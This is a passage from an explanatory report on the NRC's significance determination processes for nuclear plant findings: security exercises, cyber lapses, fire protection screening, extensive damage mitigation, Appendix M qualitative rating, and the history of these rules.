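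The commissioners want the NRC to adjust its oversight promptly if licensees' performance declines significantly. Such a decline may be harder to detect without recorded outcomes. The staff acknowledged that the agency's annual security report to Congress would need a new format, because there would be no formal results to include.

### The status of the rule since July 2026

The NRC has not clearly withdrawn the rule that a lost exercise is Green. Its security overview of 9 July 2026 lists Parts I, III and IV of Appendix E but omits Part II, the force-on-force procedure. However, the overview still mentions force-on-force in its section on appeals, and its revision note describes only a change to how minor problems are screened. On 28 August, the contents of the NRC's inspection manual still listed the September 2025 edition of Part II (NRC, 2026).

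The NRC nevertheless issued a new force-on-force inspection procedure on 5 June (NRC, *Change Notice 26-026*, 2026) and has retired the old one. The new procedure has been part of the baseline inspections since 1 July (NRC, *Security*, 2026). Groom had said in April that the change in how the NRC describes outcomes would begin within months.

Part II most likely remains in the manual but will have little use, since inspectors cannot apply a rule for ineffective exercises if they no longer call any exercise ineffective. This would make no difference in the Action Matrix, where neither a Green finding nor the absence of a finding moves a plant to a different column. It could matter more for the follow-up, because a lost exercise automatically leads to another NRC exercise under the 2025 rule, while under the staff's proposal inspectors would check the licensee's corrections during routine inspections.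 If the NRC adopted that part as written, a plant that loses an exercise no longer receives a Green finding or automatically faces another exercise, which was the most demanding consequence of losing.

### Rating cybersecurity lapses

Licensees must also protect the digital systems that support reactor safety, physical security and emergency preparedness. The NRC rates lapses in this protection under Part IV of Appendix E, which it reissued on 8 May 2026. According to the NRC's technical basis for the security ratings, the inspector considers what an attacker did or could do with the weakness and does not estimate how often attacks occur.

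The inspector first checks whether a real cyberattack has harmed one of the protected functions. If not, the inspector does an initial screen and rates the lapse Green if an attacker could not exploit it, or if the licensee's existing controls could detect, respond to and effectively mitigate an attack. Otherwise the inspector uses a separate decision tree for each kind of function.

A lapse that led to a harmful attack skips this screen because the attack has already shown what the screen would have tested, that the weakness was exploitable and that the controls did not prevent the harm. A successful attack is therefore more than bad luck for the licensee, unlike the missed firearm that happened to be in a contractor's vehicle.

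| Function | Weakness that nobody has exploited | Attack that harmed the function |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Initial screen, then a tree based on the effect on the reactor | Straight to the same tree |
| Security | Initial screen, then the impact and exploitability matrix | Straight to the matrix |
| Emergency preparedness | Green | Planning-standard rules if the function was lost during an exercise or real emergency, otherwise Green |

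The safety tree ranks lapses by how hard it would be to keep the reactor safe after an attack. A weakness that would let attackers cut the plant's outside power, or disable one risk-significant system, ranks below one that would let them disable several such systems or remove every means of shutting the reactor down safely. The NRC does not explain in its technical basis which colour each case receives.

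The NRC has risk models for these systems. An analyst could assume that the attack had succeeded and calculate the chance of core damage, much as analysts do after an unplanned shutdown. But the result would leave out the likelihood of an attack, and when NRC staff designed the security matrix, they rejected the assumption that an attack is certain.

### Borrowing the security and emergency ratings

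For security functions, the NRC reasons that a cyberattack would show up as a physical problem, such as failed alarms or doors that no longer control access. The inspector therefore assesses every part of the plant's physical protection that the weakness could affect and rates the lapse with the matrix. The cyber vulnerability in the previous section was rated White this way. The NRC did not want a second tool that might give the same failure a different colour.

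The NRC calls the borrowed process "well-established" and "proven", but it introduced the current matrix only in July 2026. Some of the exploitability factors also fit software poorly. For example, one factor is whether the public could have noticed the weakness. A flaw in a commercial product may be public knowledge while very few people know that the plant uses that product, and the NRC's level descriptions do not specify which fact should count.

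For emergency preparedness, the inspector uses the planning-standard rules only if an attack took away a planning standard's function during an exercise or a real emergency. The NRC rates all other cases Green because the licensee could still have found and fixed the problem before it harmed the emergency response.

This is more lenient than the treatment of ordinary faults. If poor maintenance leaves a plant unable to notify any outside agency within 15 minutes, the finding is Yellow even if no emergency has occurred. If a software weakness would let an attacker disable the same system at any moment, the finding is Green. The difference is partly justified because the vulnerable system still works. But an attacker can choose to disable it during an emergency, perhaps as part of the same plot, while a random fault would coincide with one only by chance.

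The rating is harder to justify when an attack has already happened. Suppose hackers silence a plant's sirens for 40 days and the licensee restores them before any exercise or emergency. Read literally, the cyber rules make this Green, while the same outage caused by poor maintenance is Yellow. An inspector could avoid the discrepancy by treating the outage as an emergency preparedness lapse in its own right, but the NRC's technical basis does not address this case.

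### Testing the controls

The initial screen depends on a judgement that a licensee's controls would work against an attack. Some licensees test their controls, and the NRC oversees them differently under its current inspection procedure, *Cybersecurity* (2026), because they can demonstrate how well their programmes perform. Such tests could provide evidence for the screen, as mock attacks do for physical security, provided licensees report the attacks that get through.

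The agency's inspector general counted hundreds of cybersecurity performance deficiencies across two rounds of inspections since 2022 and considered them a reason for continued oversight (NRC OIG, 2026). NRC staff expected many findings in the early years of a fairly new requirement and believe that compliance has since improved. They proposed inspecting every three years instead of every two, and the commissioners agreed. Planned inspection time falls from about 35 hours a year at each site to a minimum of 21. The staff conceded that inspectors could now take longer to find deficiencies that licensees miss, at a time when plants are installing more digital equipment.

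## Fire protection and large-area damage findings rated by fixed criteria around a risk calculation

The NRC can calculate the risk from a fire, though not the risk from an attack. Analysts have records of how often fires start in cabinets, motors and stray rubbish, and they can estimate how likely a fire is to destroy the equipment that keeps the reactor cool. The calculation is slow because it depends on where individual cables run. Under the NRC's *Fire Protection Significance Determination Process* (2026), Appendix F of Chapter 0609, inspectors therefore use fixed criteria to screen out small problems, and analysts calculate the risk only for the rest.

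The procedure has three phases. In Phase 1, an inspector answers yes-or-no questions, which can be enough to rate the finding minor or Green. Phase 2 is a simplified estimate of the increase in core damage frequency (CDF), and the finding is Green if the estimate is below 1 per million reactor-years. Otherwise, the finding goes to Phase 3, a detailed analysis and the only phase that can produce a White, Yellow or Red rating.

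Most of the criteria concern safe shutdown. Fire-resistant walls, doors and seals divide a plant into fire areas. For each area, the licensee must identify a safe shutdown path, a set of equipment that would survive a fire there and could shut the reactor down.

### Low and high degradation

The inspector assigns the lapse to one of eight categories, such as fire prevention or fire barriers, and then decides how badly it degraded the plant's protection. The NRC's *Degradation Rating Guidance* (2026) gives examples:

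| Feature | Low degradation | High degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Foam seal where cables pass through a wall | Less than 10% of the required depth missing | More than 10% missing |
| Fire door | Gap of up to 3/8 inch | Propped open, or latch broken |
| Sprinklers | Less than 10% of heads blocked, a working head within 10 feet of the fuel, and the system otherwise meets the code | 10% or more blocked, or no working head within 10 feet |
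| Smoke or heat detectors | Less than 10% faulty, with working ones near the fuel | More than 10% faulty |
| Fire watch during welding | Watcher has no extinguisher, but the right kind is within 30 feet | No watcher, or no suitable extinguisher |
| Shutdown procedures | Small errors that operators' experience makes up for | Incomplete training, or tools not where the procedure puts them |

A lapse that causes only low degradation of a fire protection feature is minor. The NRC's *Technical Basis Fire Protection Significance Determination Process* (2026) explains that a risk calculation would give the feature almost full credit, so the change in risk would be "essentially zero".

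High degradation covers everything from a sprinkler system that doesn't work to one that would start late. Until 2018, the guidance also had a moderate rating between high and low. Inspectors may raise a rating to high when the guidance's examples understate the problem. For example, a gas system may still put out a fire despite a small hole in the wall, but if the hole leads to the control room, the gas could force the operators to leave.

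### Questions that end the rating

For lapses with high degradation, the inspector goes through the questions for the assigned category. The table summarizes the answers that end the rating.

| Category | Minor if | Green if |
|---|---|---|
| Fire prevention and administrative controls | The lapse could not harm the shutdown strategy by making a fire likelier, larger or slower to detect | The area has adequate automatic detection and suppression |
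| Fixed detection and suppression systems | The system can still protect the shutdown equipment | No such question |
| Fire water supply | Enough water remains for shutdown equipment in the most demanding location | No such question |
| Fire confinement (barriers between areas) | The barrier would still hold, or a faulty door has no shutdown equipment near it | Spread would damage nothing further that matters, either side has adequate automatic suppression, the equipment is too far from the gap, or a door closes but does not latch (unless it encloses a gas suppression system) |
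| Manual firefighting | It concerns ordinary extinguishers, the area has adequate suppression, another hose is ready, or an error in the fire plan would not delay the brigade | No such question |
| Protection of individual cables or components | No such question | The area has adequate automatic detection and suppression, or has detection and enough remaining protection for the brigade to act in time |
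| Safe shutdown after a fire | Operators have other lighting, or the shutdown path does not need the equipment | The reactor can still reach hot shutdown |
| Main control room fires | No such question | The affected components are far enough apart, or the deficiency lasted an hour or less |

In four of the eight categories, a working suppression system in the area can end the rating. The NRC reasons that these systems put out fires quickly and reliably, and estimates that water-based ones fail about 2% of the time. If the suppression system is itself the problem, this rule does not apply, and the lapse is either minor or goes on to a calculation.

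The one-hour rule for control rooms comes from the limit of 1 per million. The NRC estimates that the main control board catches fire 0.005 times a year. If every such fire led to core damage, a deficiency would have to last less than 0.0002 of a year, or about 1.8 hours, to stay under the limit. The NRC rounded this down to one hour. The rule looks deterministic because the NRC did the risk calculation once so that inspectors would not have to repeat it. The NRC derived the 2.5-metre minimum distance between control board components in a similar way.

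If none of the questions settles the rating and the licensee has its own fire PRA, the licensee can submit its calculation. It has to show the main accident sequences and how it modelled the lapse. The finding is Green if the result is below 1 per million and a senior reactor analyst at the NRC accepts it. If the result is above that limit, it doesn't set a colour, and the NRC continues with its own analysis.

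Some lapses skip the Phase 2 calculation for other reasons. A condition that the NRC specifically approved during licensing does not count as a deficiency. Inspectors rate fire brigade performance under Appendix A, the procedure for reactors at power. The simplified Phase 2 method covers only core damage at full power, so lapses that matter mainly during shutdown go straight to Phase 3. So do lapses that could cause an early release of radioactive material, for example through a containment valve opened by a fire.

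### The calculation

The NRC's *Change Notice 04-016* (2004) added guides for estimating what a fire would damage, how fast it would grow and whether anyone would put it out in time. The current formula has six factors:

increase in CDF = duration × sum over all fire scenarios of (fire frequency × adjustments × severity × non-suppression × core damage probability)

Duration is the share of the year that the lapse lasted. Fire frequency is how often a given source, such as an electrical cabinet, catches fire. The adjustments account for things like how often people weld in the area. Severity is the chance that the fire is hot enough to damage something important, and non-suppression is the chance that nobody puts it out before it does. The last factor is the probability of core damage once the fire has caused that damage.

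The analyst starts with a rough upper bound, using a standard fire frequency for the whole area and setting severity and non-suppression to 1. The analyst then replaces the rough values with better ones, one at a time, and stops as soon as the result falls below 1 per million. The NRC advises refining the fire frequency and the core damage probability first, because severity and non-suppression rarely lower the result by more than a factor of ten.

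### A damaged seal

Suppose cables pass through a wall between a cable spreading room and a vault, and foam seals the hole around them. The spreading room also holds low-voltage electrical cabinets, while the vault contains only cables. The seal should be 12 inches deep but is missing 3 inches, or 25%, so the degradation is high.

The lapse falls in the fire confinement category. Cable trays run right beside the seal, so the inspector cannot be sure that it would hold. Cables in the safe shutdown path are close to the hole, and a fire that got through would damage them. Neither room has automatic suppression. The licensee has no fire PRA, so the finding goes to Phase 2. Adequate sprinklers in either room would have made the finding Green without a calculation.

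The NRC's standard frequencies are 0.006 fires a year for the spreading room and 0.002 for the vault. The seal was damaged for 73 days, or 0.2 of a year. The analyst cannot assume that the shutdown path would survive, because the damaged seal was supposed to protect it. The core damage probability therefore starts at 1.

| What the analyst establishes | Increase in CDF, per million reactor-years |
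|---|---|
| Upper bound: every fire in either room leads to core damage | 1,600 |
| Only fires in five cabinets could get hot enough to cause damage on the other side, and each cabinet catches fire 0.00004 times a year | 40 |
| Core damage would follow one such fire in ten | 4 |
| One cabinet fire in ten would be severe enough | 0.4 |

The finding is Green. The area and cabinet frequencies are the NRC's, and the other inputs are invented. To narrow the fires down to five cabinets, the analyst would treat the two rooms as one space and check which sources, together with any cable trays they ignited, could fill it with gas hot enough to damage the cables. If no source could, the finding would have been Green at that point.

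The upper bound is 16 times the threshold for Red, so it is useless as a rating. The NRC says the bound is very unlikely to give a Green result and is meant to show which factors to refine.

If the seal had been damaged for a whole year, the last result would have been 2 per million. The finding would then have been Green only if people or equipment could put out more than half of the severe fires in time, and otherwise it would have gone to Phase 3. Earlier editions had only three values for duration: 0.01 for up to 3 days, 0.1 for up to 30 days and 1 for anything longer, so 73 days would have counted as a full year.

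### What the screen could miss

The NRC tries to minimize false negatives, which are serious findings that the process rates too low. An overestimate only creates extra work, because the next phase corrects it. But if a question wrongly leads to a Green rating, nobody does the calculation that would reveal the mistake. The questions can save time safely only if they are strict enough to catch the rare serious lapse.

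The rule for fire wraps, the protective layers around important cables, may not be strict enough. Under the question in Appendix F, a finding is Green if the area has adequate automatic detection and suppression, however badly the wrap is damaged. The NRC justifies this only for low to moderate damage, and lapses with low degradation have already left the process as minor before this question applies. The NRC says that inspectors should evaluate highly degraded or non-functional wraps further, but Appendix F contains no such exception, so an inspector who followed the question literally could rate a missing wrap Green.

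An example in the NRC's technical basis makes it possible to check what a calculation would give. A cable runs above an electrical cabinet in a room with a halon gas system. About 32% of fires in the cabinet would be hot enough to damage the cable, which would fail after about 25 minutes. The halon would start within about 9 minutes, so the main danger is that the system fails to work, which has a probability of 5%. With the NRC's average of 0.00004 fires per cabinet per year, and assuming that core damage always follows the loss of the cable, the increase in CDF over a year is:

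0.00004 × 0.32 × 0.05 = 0.64 per million

That is Green, the same result the question gives. But two such cabinets under the same cable would give about 1.3 per million, above the limit. If only one such loss in ten led to core damage, it would take 16 cabinets to exceed the limit. The fire brigade would also put out some fires when the halon failed, which lowers the risk in each case. The question and the calculation would therefore give the same result in most cases, but the question does not require the inspector to count the cabinets or consider what the cable does. It also does not account for how long the wrap was missing, even though the NRC says that duration is considered at every stage of the analysis. Only the control room questions have a time limit.

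The simplified Phase 2 calculation has a similar weakness. The NRC says it generally leaves out human error and spurious operations, in which fire damage to a cable makes equipment start, stop or open on its own. Analysts consider these effects in Phase 3 if necessary, but a finding rated Green in Phase 2 does not reach Phase 3. Other simplifications make the estimate too high, which may compensate for these omissions.

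The evidence behind the screening questions is mostly indirect. The fire watch promptly put out at least two in three welding fires in an older industry database, which supports rating the loss of the watch as high degradation. The NRC estimates that no more than 1 fire in 1,000 would break through a sound barrier between areas and destroy the backup equipment behind it. The only fire to breach a barrier between areas in the US industry was at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, and that barrier was incomplete. When calculating the upper bound, the NRC allows for error by never assuming that a shutdown path is more than 99% reliable.

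These figures support the reasoning behind the questions but do not show how often the questions give the wrong answer. When explaining the questions, the NRC cites no set of findings that analysts both screened and put through a risk calculation. For the security matrix, by contrast, NRC staff re-rated 35 past findings. The NRC recommends a feasibility review, preferably with real examples, when staff consider one necessary for a new or heavily revised rating procedure. Analysts could test the fire questions by calculating the risk for a random sample of screened-out lapses.

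Outsiders would now find such a test harder to carry out, because in May 2026 the NRC began treating low-degradation lapses as minor, and inspection reports normally leave out minor lapses. NRC staff who think a screening result is wrong can propose a different one, but this requires a review board meeting and a division director's approval.

### Losing a large area of the plant

Appendix F mainly deals with fires in one or two areas, while Appendix L covers plans for explosions or fires that destroy a large part of the plant. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Extensive Damage Mitigation Guidelines Significance Determination Process* (2021) traces these plans to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section B.5.b of an NRC order of 25 February 2002 required licensees to prepare strategies for keeping or restoring cooling of the core and spent fuel, and for protecting the containment, after such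 damage. The first edition of Appendix L, the NRC's *B.5.b Significance Determination Process* (2009), applied to damage from a terrorist threat. The later definition covers a large fire or explosion from any cause.

The strategies include pumping water with portable equipment, running a steam-driven pump by hand, and spraying the spent fuel pool. The table gives the colours from the NRC's *Extensive Damage Mitigation Guidelines Significance Determination Process* (2021). The NRC issued a new edition on 30 April 2026.

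| Rating | What the lapse did |
|---|---|
| Green | Made one strategy unavailable |
| White | Made several unavailable, so that nobody could cool the spent fuel pool or inject water into the reactor vessel or steam generators; or took away the site's self-powered portable pumping; or left staff substantially unable to carry out the planned command and control measures |
| Yellow | Left the licensee without most of its strategies for firefighting, for limiting damage to the core, or for limiting damage to spent fuel |
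| Red | Caused a substantial failure of the strategies in one of those three areas during a real event |

For Green findings, and for strategies and pumping under White, the loss must also be unrecoverable, meaning that staff could not fix or work around the problem in time during an event. The deadline usually comes from industry guidance. Broken equipment, poor training or poor procedures can all make a strategy unavailable. For example, a working pump counts as unavailable if nobody knows how to connect it.

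The rating depends on which strategies remain as well as how many are lost. Staff have three strategies for the spent fuel pool: using equipment inside the building, filling the pool from outside, and spraying it from outside. In the NRC's example, losing all three is rated White. The table doesn't cover losing two, but that would probably be Green, since staff could still cool the fuel. Losing the portable pumping capability is White by itself, presumably because staff would need it if the plant lost its own power.

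As in emergency planning, inspectors assume that the event happens, and a lapse they find beforehand can be Yellow at most. They record how long the lapse lasted, but the table has no time limits, so a portable pump broken for a week and one broken for three years could both be White. Inspectors have more freedom here than under Appendix F, because the examples are "neither exhaustive nor controlling". The NRC kept the list short to discourage a mechanical approach, and it expects inspectors to consider every colour and use engineering judgement.

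Appendix L also has no later phase in which an analyst could calculate the risk. If the line between Green and White is in the wrong place, analysts cannot use a PRA to find out, because the rating starts from an event whose frequency they cannot estimate. Outsiders cannot easily check the ratings either, because the NRC keeps each plant's strategies confidential for security reasons and restricts the completed worksheets to official use.

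## Appendix M, structured judgement when no other tool fits

When a finding fits none of the NRC's tables, flowcharts or risk models, staff use Appendix M of Chapter 0609, *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria*. The appendix lists seven attributes of a finding, such as how long a fault lasted, and NRC managers consider them together to choose a colour. It has no numerical thresholds and, unlike Appendix L, no examples of Green, White, Yellow or Red findings.

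The steps described here come from the October 2024 edition. The NRC reissued the appendix on 30 April 2026, along with most of its other rating procedures (*Inspection Manual Change Notice ADVANCE SDP*, 2026).

### When staff may use it

Some appendices send findings directly to Appendix M. Appendix K, which covers risk assessment for maintenance work, does this when the licensee assesses that risk only qualitatively, when the work affects equipment needed in an earthquake, or when it affects equipment needed in a fire and nobody has calculated the risk.

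In all other cases, staff must conclude that no other appendix suits the finding, and a planning meeting of the Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) must agree. The usual reason is that the available information is too poor for a reliable and efficient rating. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* mentions past uses of Appendix M for external floods, for portable emergency equipment when analysts could not yet model its reliability, and for radioactive material shipped in the wrong package. The NRC had not anticipated the packaging mistake, so Appendix D had no test for it, and staff rated the finding with Appendix M while they wrote one.

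If another appendix gives a colour that seems too high or too low, staff may not use Appendix M to change it. They must keep that colour and, if they think it would lead to the wrong response, seek a deviation from the Action Matrix. A deviation changes how closely the NRC watches the plant but not the rating.

This ban is hard to enforce because someone with a forbidden reason for using Appendix M can cite a permitted one. Suppose an analyst calculates that faulty flood barriers raised the core damage frequency (CDF) by 8 per million reactor-years, which makes the finding White. The analyst may have good reason to doubt the flood frequency used in the calculation. A manager who thinks White is too lenient could cite the same doubt to get the finding moved to Appendix M.

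The order of the meetings gives some protection against choosing a method to avoid an unwelcome result. Under the NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026), the planning panel meets before staff settle on a preliminary colour. The panel chooses the method, scope, schedule and assessors, and must confirm that the finding is more than minor. Staff do not need detailed risk information at that stage, so the panel can often choose the method before anyone has a result. However, the rules do not stop staff from bringing a rough estimate to the meeting.

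### The initial evaluation

The assessment starts with a rough evaluation meant to rule out some of the colours. Staff make reasonably conservative assumptions, such as giving little or no credit for repairs during an accident. They may use a simplified version of the plant's risk model, but they do not carry out a detailed risk evaluation.

An example with invented numbers shows why this step can leave several colours possible. If a flood would almost certainly cause core damage at a plant with faulty barriers, the increase in CDF roughly equals the flood's frequency. Frequencies of 0.8, 8 and 80 per million years would make the finding Green, White and Yellow respectively, but a century or so of records is too short to distinguish between them. If no credible estimate is above 100 per million years, staff can rule out Red, but the evaluation cannot narrow the rating further.

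For emergency planning and radiation protection, the evaluation can be entirely qualitative. Staff look for comparable cases in the appendix that normally covers the subject and make a conservative estimate from those.

If the evaluation shows that the finding is Green, the rating ends and staff explain the method in the inspection report. Otherwise they record the assumptions that most affect the result, what would happen if they changed, and what information is missing. The NRC warns that in a complex system it can be hard to tell which assumptions are conservative. It also tells staff to allow for the evaluation's deliberate bias if they start the later discussion from it.

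### The seven attributes

| Attribute | What staff consider | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Defence in depth | Whether the remaining layers of protection are balanced, whether backup equipment is still independent, and whether one cause could disable several systems | More severe if the finding weakened the layers |
| Safety margin | Whether the plant still meets engineering codes and the limits in its safety analysis, with room for error | More severe if the margin shrank |
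| Extent of condition | How many systems or components the problem could affect | More severe if it was widespread |
| Degree of degradation | How badly the equipment or programme had deteriorated | More severe if it was worse |
| Exposure time | How long the problem went uncorrected | More severe if it lasted longer |
| Recovery actions | Whether established actions could restore the function or limit the harm | Less severe if they would work |
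| Additional attributes | Anything else with a clear link to safety | Either |

Staff fill in a form with one box for each attribute, using numbers, engineering analysis or a written argument as evidence. They must leave out matters that concern only licensing or that they already used to establish the performance deficiency, and they must not assume failures beyond the one they are rating. For the additional attributes, they should ask whether other decision makers would reasonably raise the same points.

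The attributes overlap, and the NRC has no rule against counting the same problem under more than one. If one installation error left two backup pumps unreliable, staff could count it under defence in depth, because the pumps no longer back each other up, and again under extent of condition, because it affected more than one pump.

Appendix M also gives the attributes no weights. Staff must ensure that the results are "weighed and combined", with inspectors, risk analysts and engineers taking part. In a risk calculation, doubling the exposure time roughly doubles the increase in CDF. Under Appendix M, a longer exposure also makes a finding worse, but staff decide by how much. The appendix cites another NRC instruction, for urgent safety issues, as one example of how to combine different kinds of evidence, but does not require staff to use it.

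The only scale that applies to every finding is the wording of the colour definitions, such as a "minimal" loss of safety margin for White and a "significant" one for Yellow, so two panels could agree on every fact in the form and still disagree about which adjective fits.

### How the panel reaches a colour

Any rating above Green goes to a second panel meeting, which has four voting members. One is a manager from the region or office responsible for the finding. The other three come from the division that runs the Reactor Oversight Process, the headquarters division with the relevant technical expertise, and the Office of Enforcement. Each member must complete a one-time online course on risk assessment and decision making. Senior reactor analysts do not vote, but panel members can ask them to attend. Inspectors must consult one before using Appendix M in a security case.

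The panel decides by consensus, which the NRC defines as an outcome that every voting member at least "generally" accepts. The director of the division that runs the oversight process, or a designee, judges whether the panel has reached consensus.

If the panel members have not agreed, they each write a one-page statement of their position and meet again, typically within two weeks. If they still disagree, a panel of deputy office directors and the deputy regional administrator takes over the decision. If that panel also fails to agree, a deputy executive director refers the case to the office directors and the regional administrator. This procedure ensures an eventual decision, but it settles disagreements by seniority and adds no evidence.

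The panel can also postpone the choice. If the staff lack information and their assumptions could move the colour across several thresholds, the preliminary rating is "greater than Green". The NRC then tells the licensee what information it needs. The panel must meet again to choose the final colour, even if the licensee does not respond.

### The flood barriers at Arkansas Nuclear One

The NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and 2* (2015), a final letter dated 22 January, rated a finding Yellow under the 2012 edition of Appendix M. The licensee, Entergy, had failed to design, build and maintain flood barriers for the buildings that held safety equipment and diesel fuel at both reactors.

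At a conference in October 2014, Entergy challenged the preliminary Yellow rating with its own calculation. It estimated that CDF had increased by 0.80 per million reactor-years at Unit 1, which would be Green, and by 1.36 per million at Unit 2, which would be White. Yellow starts at 10 per million, more than 12 times Entergy's estimate for Unit 1 and more than 7 times its estimate for Unit 2.

The NRC doubted two of Entergy's main inputs. One was the frequency of severe floods. The plant was licensed to withstand a flood above ground level, but Entergy's new model put the worst probable flood at 353.8 feet above sea level, about two and a half inches below ground level at the site. The NRC neither accepted nor rejected the new figure. It concluded that any estimate of the height or frequency of such rare floods was highly uncertain.

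The other input was recovery. Entergy said its staff could install a water-filled berm and sandbags, and could keep cooling the reactors by supplying water to the steam generators in two ways. After the conference, NRC inspectors checked these plans and found they were more complicated than Entergy had said or would not work as presented. The NRC gave some credit for recovery, but less than Entergy wanted.

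Recovery actions therefore counted in Entergy's favour, but only partly. The violations in the letter bear on other attributes. The NRC listed eight examples, including missing seals around pipes and electrical conduits, drains that staff could not close off, and openings left unsealed after Entergy abandoned a waste system. Defects at both units and in several kinds of barrier point to a wide extent of condition. A single flood could have got through many of them at once, which weakens defence in depth.

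The NRC had good reason to reject a Green rating that depended on an uncertain flood frequency and on recovery plans that failed inspection. But uncertainty about the frequency does not favour Yellow over White, since the true frequency could be higher or lower than Entergy's figure. The recovery problems and the number of defects support a more severe rating, but Appendix M does not weight its attributes, so it gives no way to tell whether this evidence supports raising the rating by one colour or two.

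The timeline does not suggest that the NRC changed methods to avoid Entergy's result, since it had already used Appendix M for the preliminary rating in September 2014, before the conference. The final letter came 135 days after that rating, so the qualitative method was not especially quick.

### Five editions and an abandoned draft

The NRC wrote Appendix M after two critical reviews of its rating process in 2002, one by a panel that examined a staff member's formal dissent and one by the agency's inspector general. A task group then recommended that the NRC deal better with uncertainty, give clearer guidance on decisions and make decisions faster. Managers already reviewed findings that the rating process could not handle, but they had no dedicated tool for rating them.

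| Edition | What the NRC wanted to fix | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | No tool for findings that were hard to calculate | First edition |
| April 2012 | Unclear entry conditions | Use allowed when other methods could not give an answer within 90 days |
| 2016 draft, never adopted | Unreliable results | Scores for the attributes and rules for combining them |
| January 2019 | Entry conditions still unclear, and a poor fit for emergency planning and radiation | 90-day test removed, attributes matched to NRC guidance on licensing changes |
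| October 2024 | Routine five-year review | Editorial changes only |
| April 2026 | Part of a wider revision of the rating procedures | Reissued |

The NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria* of April 2012 also told staff not to develop new models, run experiments or consult outside experts in depth. The 90-day test kept difficult cases from dragging on, but it made access to Appendix M depend partly on how fast the analysts worked. A calculation met the test whether it would have given a reliable answer after four months or never.

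That edition began with a worst-case estimate. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria* (2019) replaced this with an initial evaluation, because the old wording implied that staff should choose the most pessimistic value for every input. Multiplying several pessimistic values can give a result far worse than any realistic case.

### The scoring system the NRC dropped

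The draft NRC's *Technical Basis for Non-Quantitative Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making* (2016) would have removed much of the judgement. Staff would have rated the finding's effect on each attribute as low, medium or high. All the attributes would have had equal weight, to avoid subjective judgements about which mattered more. Fixed rules would then have adjusted the preliminary colour:

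| Effect on the attributes | Result |
|---|---|
| None applies | Colour stays the same |
| One or two low | Colour stays the same |
| One low and one medium | Colour may stay the same |
| Two medium | Colour may go up |
| One or more high | Colour should go up |

The worst-case estimate set a ceiling on the finding's colour. If the preliminary colour was White and the ceiling was Yellow, one high attribute would have raised the finding to Yellow, and any more could not have raised it to Red.

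The attributes had equal weights, but some could raise the colour more easily than others. The draft gave each attribute a list of criteria, and an attribute's level went up when the finding affected several of them. Defence in depth had seven criteria, so a low effect on four of them would have become high and raised the colour. Exposure time had only one, so its level could never go up in this way. The list of attributes also grew to ten, including compliance with regulatory guidelines and known weaknesses in the licensee's wider performance, and each extra attribute gave the colour another chance to go up.

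The draft's rules for combining attributes could not lower the preliminary colour, but another passage allowed a reduction from the ceiling, so it is unclear how much a good recovery plan would have helped a licensee. The draft also treated ranks as quantities, as the averaging in the 2026 security matrix does.

NRC staff dropped the scoring system after feedback from inside and outside the agency. They also said that other changes had made the rating process more efficient and that they were using Appendix M less often. Its use had risen temporarily, partly because of flooding findings.

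### Predictability and the chosen result

Critics can object that a licensee cannot predict which colour Appendix M will give a finding, and that a panel could choose the colour first and fill in the form afterwards. NRC documents lend support to the first objection. The 2016 draft reported feedback that use of the appendix might have led to "less than optimal decision making" and unreliable results. The commissioners had also asked staff whether the use of qualitative factors needed clarifying to make it more transparent and predictable.

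On the second point, the NRC relies on the planning panel and on the ban, which in the 2016 draft stated that staff should not use the appendix when existing tools give a result that "may be different than what is desired". The staff also argue that a risk-informed process can legitimately use engineering judgement when no suitable tool exists. They say they may develop a dedicated tool if a type of finding becomes common, which happened in the packaging case.

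These safeguards control when staff use Appendix M but do little to make its results repeatable, and repeatability is the NRC's own standard of objectivity. In its technical basis, the agency cites no test in which separate teams used the appendix to rate the same finding. Such a test would be easy to run, since two panels could read the same file and choose a colour independently.

The objection is weaker if the alternative is a calculation with unreliable inputs. At Arkansas Nuclear One, a calculated colour would have depended on a flood frequency that the NRC and Entergy could not settle, so it would have been no easier to predict. A calculation does make it easier to see where the two sides disagree, because each can point to the number it rejects and show how the result changes without it. Under Appendix M, the initial evaluation can make this possible for the assumptions that staff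 write down. After that, the licensee has to argue about how much each attribute should count, and the NRC has not given a standard for deciding this.

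## Why the rules were rewritten between 2000 and 2026

Disputes over how much each factor should count also arise outside Appendix M. Since 2000 the NRC has replaced most of its security rating tools, largely because its staff could give the same lapse different colours. In 2026 it also changed the test that decides whether a lapse in any area gets a colour.

### The security procedure that lasted ten months

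The ROP replaced a programme called the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, which had a reputation for inconsistent and subjective ratings. The new process began on 1 April 2000, and the NRC issued its first procedure for rating physical security findings three weeks later. On 27 February 2001 it replaced that procedure with an interim one that the commissioners had approved. The NRC explains in its revision history only that the first version was "incompatible with assessing the significance of inspection findings".

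The agency does not say there what was incompatible. One possible cause is a scale based on core damage, which would have given useless results for mock attacks. The revision history does not show whether the first procedure used such a scale. If mock attackers destroyed a complete target set, a real attack like it would probably lead to core or fuel damage. If the analyst assumed one such attack a year, the increase in core damage frequency (CDF) would be close to 1 per reactor-year, about 10,000 times the threshold for Red. Every exercise the guards lost would then be rated Red, whether the problem was one faulty radio or a bad strategy.

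The analyst could reach another colour only by choosing a lower frequency for attacks. One attack in 20,000 years would make the loss Yellow, one in 200,000 years White, and one in 2 million years Green, so the colour would depend on the analyst's guess.

The interim procedure was a flowchart that the NRC soon had to correct. On 23 March 2001 it fixed an error in the first line, where "green" should have been "white". For 24 days, an inspector who followed the printed chart could have given a lapse the wrong colour. In August the agency added definitions and reordered some of the boxes. Until then, inspectors had used the chart for more than five months without agreed meanings for its terms, so they could have read the same box differently and reached different results. The NRC revised the procedure again in 2005, to match its newer security inspections, and rewrote it completely in 2012.

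### From discretion and worksheets to decision trees

Inspectors came to rely on a worksheet and a significance screen for lapses that no flowchart covered. They used the worksheet to identify which parts of the security programme a lapse affected and which elements of the NRC's inspection procedures the licensee had not met. They used the screen to assess the lapse's effect on the plant's defences, using a set of selected events with common characteristics. Most security findings above Green came from the screen.

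The NRC explains in the draft technical basis of October 2025 why it moved several subjects out of these tools. The last row of the table gives King's reasons for replacing the rest.

| Subject | Older method | What went wrong | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsecured Safeguards Information | Qualitative considerations and managers' discretion | Results were not consistent or repeatable | Decision tree |
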